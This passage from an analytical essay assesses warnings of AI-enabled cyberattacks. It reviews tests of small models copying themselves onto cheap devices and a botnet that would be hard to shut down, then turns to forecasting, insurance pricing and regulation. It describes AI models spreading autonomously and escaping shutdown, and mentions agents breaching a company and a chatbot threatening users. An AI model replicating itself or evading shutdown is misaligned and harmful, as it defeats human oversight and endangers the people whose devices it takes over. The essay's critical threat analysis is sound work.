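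Lee's argument also doesn't apply to a worm that a model has finished writing, because shutting off the model wouldn't stop copies that were already spreading. Sabin reports that researchers at the security company Calif recently used AI to help build a worm that could hijack accounts on the messaging service WeChat and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking on anything. The worm took over accounts rather than whole computers, so it falls short of what Halstead and Righetti mean by an elite exploit. It is still better evidence that AI could help an attack spread widely than the break-in at Hugging Face, which affected a single company.

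### Anthropic's experiments with cheap devices

Anthropic's experiments concern the household devices in the table. On October 12, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argued in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months away from copying themselves across products such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. The malware would carry the model or download a fresh copy from a public site, then run it on the hijacked hardware.

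Zhou and Freeman tested parts of this process separately. They tested whether a small model could get itself running on nine types of unfamiliar device. The model had 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is tiny by current standards. It got a model running on eight of the nine types.

*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that Anthropic also tested whether cheap devices could run a larger model. It connected 15 Android TV boxes, bought for about $55 each, and ran a model with 26 billion parameters. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. The UK AI Security Institute allowed models 2.5 million tokens for each of its hacking puzzles, which would take 74 days at that speed. The actual time would be shorter, because models read text faster than they write it, but hacking with these devices would still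 be very slow.

A large botnet could make up for some of this slowness by having many groups of devices work at once. If 3 million TV boxes worked in groups of 15, together they would produce about 78,000 tokens a second, roughly as many as 1,600 agents in a data center writing 50 tokens a second each. That swarm would be only slightly larger than the 1,200 agents that shared a message board in July, and its agents would have to use a much weaker model. Many cameras and routers have less memory than a TV box.

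The spreading test used eight simulated Android devices behind a firewall. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, reached all eight in four of five trials. With so few trials, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent. Zhou and Freeman had left a debugging connection on the devices open without a password, so they treat the result as an upper bound. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that they had removed some security steps.

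Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Zhou and Freeman expect that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026. Anthropic can check that forecast within weeks by repeating the tests on new models.

Saxton's own experiment illustrates how unreliable very small models can be. He ran a 1-billion-parameter model on a cheap computer that helps run his house and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control. It tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. His model was far smaller than the ones Anthropic used, so the result is weak evidence of what theirs can do.

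### Did Anthropic supply the missing mechanism?

Zhou and Freeman explained part of how AI could take over the internet. They showed that an AI model doesn't always need a data center, which answers a common objection to the idea of AI running on the open internet. They also explained that an AI worm, unlike an ordinary one, could work out how to use devices the worm's makers never planned for. This partly answers Dhamani, since the variety of devices on the internet is less of an obstacle to a program that can adapt to them. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was troubled by the possibility that AI could become a worm that improvises ways to hijack devices, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

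But they didn't show how the worm would break into properly secured devices, which was Martin's first question. Millions of devices aren't properly secured, so a worm could still find devices to infect, but it would have trouble reaching the business computers and data centers where most of the possible damage would occur.

The experiments also concern a different danger from the one in Amodei's essay. He was worried about a swarm more capable than OpenAI's unreleased models, and the models that fit on TV boxes are far less capable. Zhou and Freeman suggest that a small model could take over data-center processors to gain more computing power, which would connect the two dangers. That step would require breaking into some of the better-defended computers on the internet, and their experiments provide the least evidence for it.

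According to Geo News, Martin called the post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" and said that running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make". His charge of exaggeration applies more to how the warning was received than to the post itself, which contains most of the necessary caveats. Zhou and Freeman said their tests were simplified and admitted that they didn't "yet have a full rogue replicator".

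Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the broader suspicion that AI companies warn of disaster to sell their products. He points out that many of their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey he cites, more than half of 1,580 AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad.

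This is good evidence that the leaders believe what they say. It doesn't answer Martin's argument, because sincere people can exaggerate too, and the survey wasn't about botnets. The TV box experiment depends less on anyone's sincerity because other researchers could repeat it, and the 15 boxes cost only about $825.

### How large have botnets been?

Past botnets give some idea of what taking over the internet would involve. In 2016, a malicious program called Mirai infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and more than 600,000 at its peak that November, according to 字母榜. It searched the internet for cameras, routers and similar devices and tried to log in with common factory passwords. The early version used only 64 combinations of username and password.

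On March 19, 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had infected a total of more than 3 million devices. The botnets' operators had rented the devices to other criminals, who used them for hundreds of thousands of attacks, most of which flooded websites with traffic.

If about 20 billion devices are connected to the internet, those four botnets together controlled 0.015 percent of them. To control even 1 percent, a swarm would need 200 million devices, 67 times as many as all four had.

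Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator that carries its own model to double in number every few days, which is slow for a worm. The table shows how long it would take to grow from a single device if it doubled every three or seven days and nothing slowed or stopped it.

| Size | Devices | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai's first day | 65,000 | 48 days | 16 weeks |
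| Mirai's peak | 600,000 | 58 days | 19 weeks |
| Four botnets of March 2026 | 3 million | 65 days | 22 weeks |
| 1 percent of 20 billion devices | 200 million | 83 days | 28 weeks |

At these speeds, the worm would take at least seven weeks to infect as many devices as Mirai did in a day. If its growth went unchecked, it could still infect 200 million devices within the six to 12 months Amodei gave. In practice, its growth would slow as it ran out of easily infected devices, as WannaCry's would have.

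The slow start might also help the worm spread unnoticed, unlike Mirai, which was very easy to spot. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, it would reach only about 1,000 after a month, and security companies might not notice the worm until it had infected many more.

### Could anyone remove it?

Police can often stop a botnet by seizing the servers that send it commands. Zhou and Freeman argue that a self-copying model would be hard to shut down because it has "no centralized point to shut off". This answers Martin's question about persistence, but criminals had already built botnets without a central server, and these are harder but not impossible to stop. One of them, GameOver Zeus, infected at least half a million computers before the FBI and its partners disrupted it in 2014.

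Defenders only have to remove the worm faster than it spreads, not clean every device. If it doubles every three days, its numbers grow by about 26 percent a day, so removing roughly 21 percent of infected devices each day would stop the growth. If it doubles every seven days, removing about 9 percent a day would be enough. WannaCry doubled about every 1.2 hours at first, so defenders would have had to clean half the infected machines every 1.2 hours to stop its growth.

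Removing 21 percent a day would still be difficult, because most people never update a TV box and wouldn't know that someone had hijacked it. Internet providers are better placed to act because they can block infected devices or the traffic between them, and a model that needs 15 devices to work together produces a lot of that traffic. If the worm downloads its model from a public site, the site can remove the model, though other copies may remain. An adaptive worm could try to get around these measures, and nobody has tested how well a small model would do against people trying to stop it.

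Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thinks that after the summer's incidents it is reasonable to consider AI models spreading by themselves, but she warns against treating this as a prediction. She told Reuters that the likelihood is unknown: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". Few people on either side would disagree with that, so their dispute is about how likely it is.

### What does the claim leave undefined?

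Dhamani thought it would be more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice. It could mean that a swarm of agents infects most of the devices connected to the internet, controls the equipment that carries traffic between networks, or can knock out any service it chooses. Someone could knock out any chosen service with a small fraction of all devices, but nobody has come close to infecting most of them.

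The damage estimate doesn't show which meaning Amodei had in mind. NotPetya cost about $17,000 per infected machine. At that rate, $200 billion of damage would require about 12 million machines, or 0.06 percent of 20 billion. Those would have to be computers that companies depend on, since wiping a $55 TV box does very little harm. So a swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage without taking over the internet, and proving a complete takeover impossible wouldn't refute this part of the warning.

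"Capable" is just as unclear. Amodei wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of a takeover, so the absence of one by September 2027 wouldn't prove him wrong. He didn't say whether the swarm would use a public or unreleased model, whether its safeguards would be on, or how much computing power it would have. OpenAI's agents had reduced safeguards and plenty of computing power. A claim about similar agents in a laboratory is much easier to believe than one about agents that have to find their own computers.

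Amodei also didn't say how long a botnet must last to be "persistent", or whether it must remain under the swarm's control as well as stay on the devices. Conficker, a worm from 2008, stayed on more than a million computers for years after security companies had cut its makers off from most of them, and it did little further harm. Zhou and Freeman wrote that their replicator would be "challenging to shut down", but the Geo News headline has the much stronger "impossible to shut down".

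## How can a warning be written so that events can count against it?

On November 13, 2026, the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates announced that it assumes a one-in-three chance of an "economically destabilizing" attack within a year when making investment decisions. *Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* (Attar and Habib, 2026) gave both a probability and a deadline, whereas Amodei's warning about a botnet had only a deadline. But "economically destabilizing" has no agreed meaning, so in November 2027 two people could look at the same attack and disagree about whether Bridgewater had been right.

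Bridgewater's estimate of one in three could be unremarkable or extraordinary, depending on how much damage it refers to. Halstead and Righetti put the base rate for worms that do at least $1 billion of damage at about 13 percent a year, and Bridgewater's figure is about two and a half times that. Extrapolating from the same base rate gave one $100 billion attack every 77 to 770 years. If Bridgewater meant damage on that scale, its figure is roughly 25 to 250 times the extrapolated rate.

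It's also unclear whether the fund's one-in-three figure is its best guess or a deliberately cautious number for planning. Suppose an attack would cost a portfolio 20 percent of its value, and full protection against that loss costs 2 percent. Buying the protection makes sense at any probability above 10 percent, so a fund would make the same trade whether it believed the probability was 15 percent or 33 percent.

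### Five steps

Someone who wants events to be able to count against a warning can write it in five steps:

1. Name the attacker, the target, the amount of damage and the date, or state that any attacker or target will do.
2. Say what AI must contribute.
3. Choose the source of the damage figure and the people who will settle disputes.
4. Give a probability.
5. List events that should happen earlier if the warning is right, with a number and a date for each.

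A good model is RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), a question that 67 forecasters answered between December 2025 and July 2026. A "yes" required a state or state-linked group to disrupt critical infrastructure in one of 19 listed countries, with substantial help from AI. An outage of two hours or a loss of more than $1 million was enough. Pure espionage and blocked attacks didn't count. The forecasters' last combined estimate was 4 percent, and no such attack happened.

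Whether an attack counted depended on details such as the list of countries. Poland wasn't on it, so the December 2025 attack on about 30 Polish energy sites couldn't have counted, however much AI the attackers used. The rule on AI is weaker because credible news reports that called an attack "AI-powered" were enough to satisfy it. A journalist's choice of words could therefore have decided the question, even if the attackers would have succeeded without AI.

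Looser wording makes a warning harder to test. Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal* (2025), a question on a public forecasting platform, drew only three forecasters, whose combined forecast was a 19 percent chance of such an attack in 2025. Claude carried out much of the Chinese espionage campaign that year, but people could still disagree about whether 30 targets and a handful of successful intrusions make an attack "large-scale".

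With the first four steps applied, Bridgewater's warning might read:

> There is a 33 percent chance that between November 13, 2026 and November 12, 2027, one cyberattack, or several coordinated by one group, will do at least $100 billion of direct economic damage in the G20 countries. An attack by anyone on any business or public service counts, but only if investigators find that AI did work the attackers could not have done at that scale without it. Five judges, chosen now by Bridgewater and its critics, will take the median of three published damage estimates and rule by the end of 2028.

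Bridgewater may have meant something much smaller. It could make its meaning clear by giving probabilities for several levels of damage, such as 33 percent for at least $10 billion and 8 percent for at least $100 billion. A $15 billion attack would then count in its favor, and no one would have to decide whether the economy had been "destabilized".

Whether AI enabled an attack is the hardest condition to judge. A forecaster could drop that condition, predict the total number of attacks above a threshold, and compare the result with the years before capable models existed. Nobody could then use the forecast to show that AI caused a particular attack, but the judges would have much less to argue about.

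The source of the damage figure matters because estimates of cyber losses differ widely. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts the worldwide cost at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI counts only what people report to it, while GovAI used surveys of victims and added the cost of defenses. A 20 percent rise in GovAI's total would add $100 billion of harm, but nobody could reliably detect it with estimates this uncertain.

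The cost of a single event is also hard to estimate. Four days after a large Microsoft 365 outage on November 12, 2026, *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* (Willard, 2026) reported estimates of the insured loss from $100 million to $1 billion. If insurers cover 10 to 20 percent of the total loss, the share Parametrix expected after the CrowdStrike outage, the total could be between $500 million and $10 billion.

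### When an outage isn't an attack

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, reported that more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity unanimously expected constant and highly disruptive cyberattacks over the next 18 months. The two journalists gave no numbers and wrote that they weren't making a forecast, but part of what the leaders told them could still turn out wrong. Even the leaders' best case includes regular outages and small scares, such as losing bank access or air travel for a day. If nothing like that happens by May 2028, the leaders will have been too pessimistic.

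If disruptions at airports and banks happen often, those who predicted them will have been right, but Bridgewater could still be wrong, because a country can have many such disruptions without an attack that destabilizes its economy.

Many of those bad days may not involve attackers. In November 2026, Microsoft's services failed, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights, and Chase customers had trouble with their accounts. VandeHei and Allen write that most of these malfunctions appear to have come from companies and the government trying to secure their systems against future attacks. Counting them as attacks would mean treating problems caused by hasty repairs as evidence for the warning that prompted the repairs.

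Attar and Habib sensibly advise investors to pay attention to major outages even when nobody is sure that an attacker was involved, because those who wait for proof will act too late. But counting every outage is a bad way to score a forecast of cyberattacks. If a country has 10 large outages one year and 20 the next, and attackers cause four of them each year, the count will suggest that the danger has doubled although attacks haven't increased.

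The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question dealt with part of this problem by excluding disruption that came solely from defensive measures. Judges also need time to find the cause. A panel took eleven months to conclude that Spain's blackout wasn't caused by a cyberattack, so the rewritten forecast lets the judges rule as late as the end of 2028.

If AI finds flaws so quickly that companies must patch in a hurry, the resulting outages are part of AI's marginal risk. An estimate of AI's harm to society should include these outages, but a count of AI-enabled attacks should not.

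### What would a quiet year show?

Suppose one forecaster says there is a 33 percent chance of a destabilizing attack each year, another says 3 percent, and a reader thinks they are equally likely to be right. The chance of a year without an attack is 67 percent if the first forecaster is right and 97 percent if the second is. After one such year, the reader's probability that the first is right should fall from 50 percent to 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.97), or about 41 percent.

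An attack would have a much larger effect, raising trust in the worried forecaster from 50 to about 92 percent, because an attack is 11 times as likely under the 33 percent forecast as under the 3 percent one.

| Quiet years in a row | Trust in the forecaster who says 33 percent a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 8 | 5% |

If the year in Bridgewater's forecast passes without an attack, critics should become only a little more skeptical, though they will probably call the forecast a failure. A reader who averages the two forecasts would lower their estimate of the yearly chance of an attack from 18 percent to about 15 percent. The worried forecaster would need eight years without an attack to drop to 5 percent, and by then the AI models that prompted the warning will be long out of date.

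### Precursors

A precursor is an observable event that should become more common before a catastrophe if the warning is right. Precursors happen more often than catastrophes, so tracking them can test a warning within months and show which part of it was wrong.

Attar and Habib already track several relevant measures. They report that the number of zero-days attackers are using has roughly doubled since the release of the first open models that were good at hacking. The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation has fallen from a month to 11 days. Their own count of cyber incidents has also risen sharply. MarketWatch's *Here's the precise moment when cyberattacks started increasing exponentially* (2026) points out that the surge coincided with the release of GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model.

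These figures are a reasonable basis for concern, but they have weaknesses. Bridgewater's count uses public disclosures, media coverage and company filings, so it can rise just because reporters and companies pay more attention to hacking. The fund also adjusts the count for late reports, which makes the newest part of the curve depend partly on its assumptions. A surge that follows a model's release could also have another cause, such as the release of other models around the same time.

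The 11-day average could also mislead. A flaw disclosed two weeks ago can't yet have taken a month to exploit, so recent flaws will always seem to be exploited quickly. A fair comparison would follow every group of flaws for the same number of days.

Attar and Habib looked at these numbers before they published the warning, so the numbers help explain why Bridgewater is worried, but only later data can test the warning. The table lists five precursors that could be used for that test. The probabilities are made up to show how the test works, and each side would have to supply its own.

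| Precursor | Source and date | Worried forecaster | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use at least twice as many zero-days in the first half of 2027 as in the previous half-year | US government catalog of exploited flaws, June 30, 2027 | 50% | 15% |
| Flaws disclosed from January to March 2027 and exploited within 90 days take under 6 days on average | Same catalog and makers' disclosure dates, June 30, 2027 | 50% | 20% |
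| Reported US cybercrime losses for 2026 reach $31 billion | The FBI's next annual report, 2027 | 60% | 25% |
| An AI-enabled attack stops payments for 24 hours at a bank with over a million customers | The bank's regulator, November 12, 2027 | 60% | 15% |
| An AI-enabled attack does at least $1 billion of damage | The five judges, on events up to November 12, 2027 | 65% | 10% |

If none of the five events happened and they were independent, the odds in favor of the worried forecaster would fall by a factor of about 28. Trust in the forecaster would drop from 50 percent to between 3 and 4 percent. If the reader had looked only for the catastrophe that year, trust would have dropped to 41 percent. The zero-day, exploitation-time and FBI results alone would cut trust to about 16 percent, months before Bridgewater's deadline.

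The precursors aren't independent, because one very capable open model could cause all of them. If they always occurred together or not at all, seeing none of them would be no stronger evidence than the absence of one, and the odds would fall by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6. The best set of precursors therefore covers different steps, such as finding flaws, using them against real victims and causing expensive damage.

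The $31 billion figure comes from forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in May and June 2026. The median expert forecast for reported losses in 2026 was $25 billion if AI progresses slowly through 2030, and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. Losses grew by about 27 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, and at that rate they would reach about $27 billion in 2026. A result above $31 billion would therefore be a real departure from the trend. It would still be weak evidence about destructive attacks, because many of the experts expected fraud with AI-made voices, videos and messages to drive the increase.

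Theft of an AI model could be another precursor. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a forecast that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed model, the numbers needed to run a private copy. Such a theft might do little immediate damage, but it would give attackers a strong model without its company's safeguards. The report's makers grade their forecasts the following year.

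Forecasters also need to say beforehand how much each precursor would change their estimate. Otherwise, a forecaster whose precursors never occur can decide afterward that they didn't matter. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* offers a possible method, using nine risk models that connect AI's abilities to steps in an attack. Its estimates come from human experts and, as an experiment, from AI models that simulate experts. A forecaster could use such a risk model to say how much a given test result should raise the estimate of expected damage. However, the paper's estimates are tentative, and the simulated experts need checking as much as the human ones.

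### Scoring the forecasters

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. If Bridgewater's attack doesn't happen, a forecast of 33 percent scores 0.33², or about 0.11, and a forecast of 3 percent scores 0.0009. If it does happen, the 33 percent forecast scores about 0.45 and the 3 percent forecast about 0.94.

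The score works well for fairly frequent events, such as the precursors, but badly for rare ones, because ignoring a small danger barely worsens a forecaster's score. Suppose an attack has a 1 percent chance each year and happens once in a century. A forecaster who said 1 percent every year would finish with a score of 0.0099, and one who said the attack was impossible would finish with 0.0100. In about nine decades out of ten, no attack would happen and the forecaster who called it impossible would score better.

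A logarithmic score reduces this problem. It depends on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so someone who gives an attack zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it occurs. But the score can't make up for the lack of attacks to test forecasts against, and even a century of data is very little for measuring a 1 percent risk.

Some public forecasts of AI-enabled attacks have excellent Brier scores for this reason. In the Metaculus question *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), 84 forecasters gave a 1 percent chance of a disaster widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025, and it didn't happen. In *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (Metaculus, 2023), 132 forecasters put the chance below 1 percent, and that didn't happen either. Answering zero to both questions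 would have scored slightly better, so the results are weak evidence that these forecasters could recognize a dangerous year.

The 4 percent forecast for a state attack on infrastructure was the crowd's last estimate before the question closed, when forecasters had already seen nearly all of the six months. The estimate from the day the question opened would be a much better test of foresight.

### Have forecasters been too cautious about AI?

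The longest run of recent forecasting results concerns AI's abilities, which most forecasters underestimated. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. He found that superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

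His own predictions were among those that failed. He had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median guess was that AI wouldn't solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

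Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median predictions for 2025 were mostly close, including the one for FrontierMath. The exception was Cybench, a hacking test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. This makes it harder to dismiss warnings about AI's hacking ability as exaggeration.

Todd suggests, as a rule of thumb, that whatever company leaders expect in six months will take six to 18. Under this rule, Amodei's six to 12 months becomes six months to three years. But the rule comes from predictions about AI progress in general, and it could only adjust the date by which a swarm might be able to take over the internet, not the likelihood that one would do so or the damage that would follow.

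Todd and most other forecasters expected little change in GDP or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. AI abilities can improve quickly without changing the economy much, because companies and workers take time to adjust. Damage from cyberattacks also depends on what people do, so forecasters who underestimated test scores may not have underestimated the damage.

The comparison with GDP is only partly reassuring. AI companies' revenue, which depends on what customers do, also grew faster than superforecasters expected. And a catastrophic attack requires only one group to use the technology well, rather than the millions of people who must change how they work before GDP changes.

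Expert knowledge may not make forecasts much more accurate. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to predict risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. That is some reason to give the two groups' estimates of cyber damage similar weight.

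### What forecasters expect now

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert put it at 62 percent, the median superforecaster at 70 percent and the general public at 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031.

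This implies that the experts see about a 16 percent chance by 2031, or roughly 3 percent a year, though multiplying medians gives only a rough figure. The panel's question covers far more than cyberattacks, since an accident with an AI-controlled vehicle that kills 50 people would also count. The experts' estimate for a $100 billion cyberattack alone must therefore be lower, which puts them far from Bridgewater if the fund meant an attack of that size. However, they answered before the break-in at Hugging Face and might give a higher figure today.

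Other forecasters disagree with the panel too. In late 2025, Metaculus users gave a 40 percent chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 1,000 people or do at least $200 billion of damage before 2032. Such a disaster would almost certainly also meet the panel's lower thresholds, so the 40 percent and the panel's 16 percent can't both be right. Readers who look up only one forecast could be alarmed or reassured, depending on which one they find.

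### What insurance prices can show

Insurers and investors lose money if they underestimate the danger, so their prices might be a better guide to what they believe than a survey. The clearest prices come from catastrophe bonds. An insurer sells the bond and pays investors extra interest. If a specified disaster costs more than a set amount, the insurer keeps some or all of the investors' money to pay claims.

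Suppose a safe bond pays 4 percent, and a one-year cyber catastrophe bond pays 14 percent but leaves investors with nothing if the disaster happens. The two bonds have the same expected return if the chance of disaster is about 9 percent. Investors normally want a reward for taking the risk, so their estimate of the chance is probably lower. If they thought it was one in three, they would need at least about 56 percent interest to match the safe bond's expected return.

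Real prices are harder to interpret, because few of these bonds exist. Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, reported in September that insurers had issued none in the main private market so far that year, and attributed this to wider market conditions. Then, ten days after Bridgewater's warning, the insurer Beazley set out to raise at least $200 million with another (Evans, 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*). This isn't much evidence of new alarm, since Beazley had already done four such deals. The interest investors demand will be more informative.

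Prices can also change without any change in investors' beliefs about risk. Investors accept less interest for the same risk when they have plenty of money and few bonds to buy. In October 2026, the extra interest on catastrophe bonds of all kinds fell to its lowest level since 2017. *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017* (Evans, 2026) attributed part of the fall to the season.

A cyber catastrophe bond can also be safe for investors even when the risk of a serious attack is high. In July 2026, *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence* (Willard, 2026) reported the investment manager Man Group's view that existing bonds could cope with the effects of Anthropic's model. That might mean that large attacks are unlikely, or only that losses must be enormous before investors have to pay. The Microsoft outage caused an insured loss of up to $1 billion,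 well below that level.

Insurance prices don't reflect some of the worst attacks because policies exclude them. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required its insurers' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. An insurer may exclude an attack it thinks is very unlikely because it couldn't pay every customer at once, so the exclusion is evidence that insurers fear the size of the loss but doesn't show how likely they think it is. Courts can also disagree with insurers about what an exclusion covers. After NotPetya, Merck's insurers refused to pay because they considered the worm an act of war, and a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023.

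Share prices are even less direct evidence. A fund of cybersecurity stocks rose 6.1 percent on November 18, 2026, after a week of hacks and outages, according to MarketWatch. Investors may have expected more attacks or more company spending on preventing them, or they may have reacted to Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, raising its forecast that day.

Comparing bond prices would provide better evidence than looking at any single price. If investors began to demand three percentage points more for cyber bonds while the price of hurricane bonds stayed the same, a general shortage of money couldn't explain the difference. Investors would probably have become more worried about cyberattacks, although there are so few cyber bonds that the loss of one large buyer could also move the market.

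## How should governments act while evidence is scarce?

Governments have to decide on rules before anyone can check the accuracy of forecasts of a catastrophic attack. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities change quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about the risks. A government that acts early may get stuck with rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave the public unprotected.

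The International AI Safety Report 2026 shows how quickly a review of the evidence can fall behind. The report, which had more than 100 contributing experts, covers evidence published before December 2025. It appeared in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Laws take even longer. Bengio and colleagues note that major legislation typically takes years, while the best models improve from month to month.

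Governments have a reason to act earlier on open-weight models than on models a company can still switch off, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A mistaken reporting rule is easier to undo, since a legislature can write it to expire after three years, although auditors who earn a living from the rule may fight to keep it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) suggests asking what evidence would support or challenge a claimed risk, and whether it will arrive in time to change course. Researchers could probably finish a trial of how much AI helps hackers write exploits before Congress passed a major bill. But equally good evidence about whether a foreign government would attack the power grid may never arrive, so waiting for it makes little sense.

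### Does the evidence have to come first?

Some researchers and officials want strong evidence before governments restrict AI. A 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument when he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024.

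There is a good case for this position. Regulators have limited staff, and a rule aimed at the wrong step in an attack wastes their time and companies' money. Evidence can also point to a cheaper remedy. If most attackers get in through unpatched software, helping utilities install patches would prevent attacks whether or not they involve AI, and the government wouldn't need to settle how dangerous the newest model is.

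Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what they can easily measure. A clean safety record can mislead them too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew.

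Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier shuttle flights, so they had evidence of danger before the Challenger disaster. The example therefore supports looking for warning signs within a clean record, which is a narrower lesson than distrusting any clean record. For cyberattacks, similar warning signs would be near misses, which a count of catastrophes leaves out.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's calls for more research on smoking, which helped the industry delay regulation. The comparison shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence. But by the mid-1960s, researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and nobody has comparable evidence about an AI-enabled catastrophe, so a company that asks for more evidence today could be either stalling or right.

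A better test is whether the people who ask for evidence support rules that would produce it. On that test, the two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues criticize five of the 2024 article's authors for not disclosing ties to companies that regulation might affect. But they acknowledge that the article called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though it gave regulators no particular role in these.

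Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their AI, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company can sell. Process rules govern how developers go about it, and are more like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They argue that scarce evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 process measures, such as registering models and reporting incidents. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine by February 2025, and the United States only one, a national AI institute. California and New York have since passed laws that fill some of the American gaps.

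Process rules can still do harm. Casper and colleagues call the risk of registering too many models "practically negligible", which seems right if registering means filling in a form that takes a day. Giving outsiders access to an unreleased model that can break into well-defended networks is riskier, because each new copy or account gives thieves another target. Participants in a 2025 roundtable, summarized in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), said many AI companies' security was closer to a university's or a startup's than to what such technology needs.

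The paperwork companies submit can also give them influence over the regulator. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. A company could comply with a disclosure law by submitting a thousand pages of test results in which the most important result is hard to find. Regulators therefore need staff who can understand the reports as well as the power to demand them.

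### When does a rule pay for itself?

Suppose a rule would cost $500 million a year and cut the chance of a $100 billion attack by a fifth. If the yearly chance without the rule is p, the rule prevents an average of p × 0.2 × $100 billion in damage a year. That exceeds the rule's cost if p is above 2.5 percent. For a $10 billion attack, p would have to be above 25 percent.

This calculation shows when people who disagree about the risk should still agree about the rule. The two forecasters in the Bridgewater example put the yearly chance of a destabilizing attack at 33 percent and 3 percent. If they mean a $100 billion attack, the rule would save an average of $6.6 billion a year by the first estimate and $600 million by the second, so both should support it. If they mean a $10 billion attack, the savings would be $660 million and $60 million, so only the first forecaster should support it.

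The result also depends heavily on whether AI has changed the rate of attacks. Most extrapolations from past losses imply a $100 billion attack once every 77 years or less often, which is at most 1.3 percent a year. Someone who trusts those figures and thinks AI hasn't changed the rate should reject the rule. The rough 3 percent a year from the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also covers many other AI disasters, so their figure for a $100 billion cyberattack may be above or below 2.5 percent.

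The rule's effect is often even less certain than the chance of an attack. Bengio and colleagues write that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice is still limited. The table shows how the break-even chance changes if a $500 million rule works less well than its supporters hope.

| Cut in the chance of an attack | Break-even yearly chance, $100 billion attack | Break-even yearly chance, $10 billion attack |
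|---|---|---|
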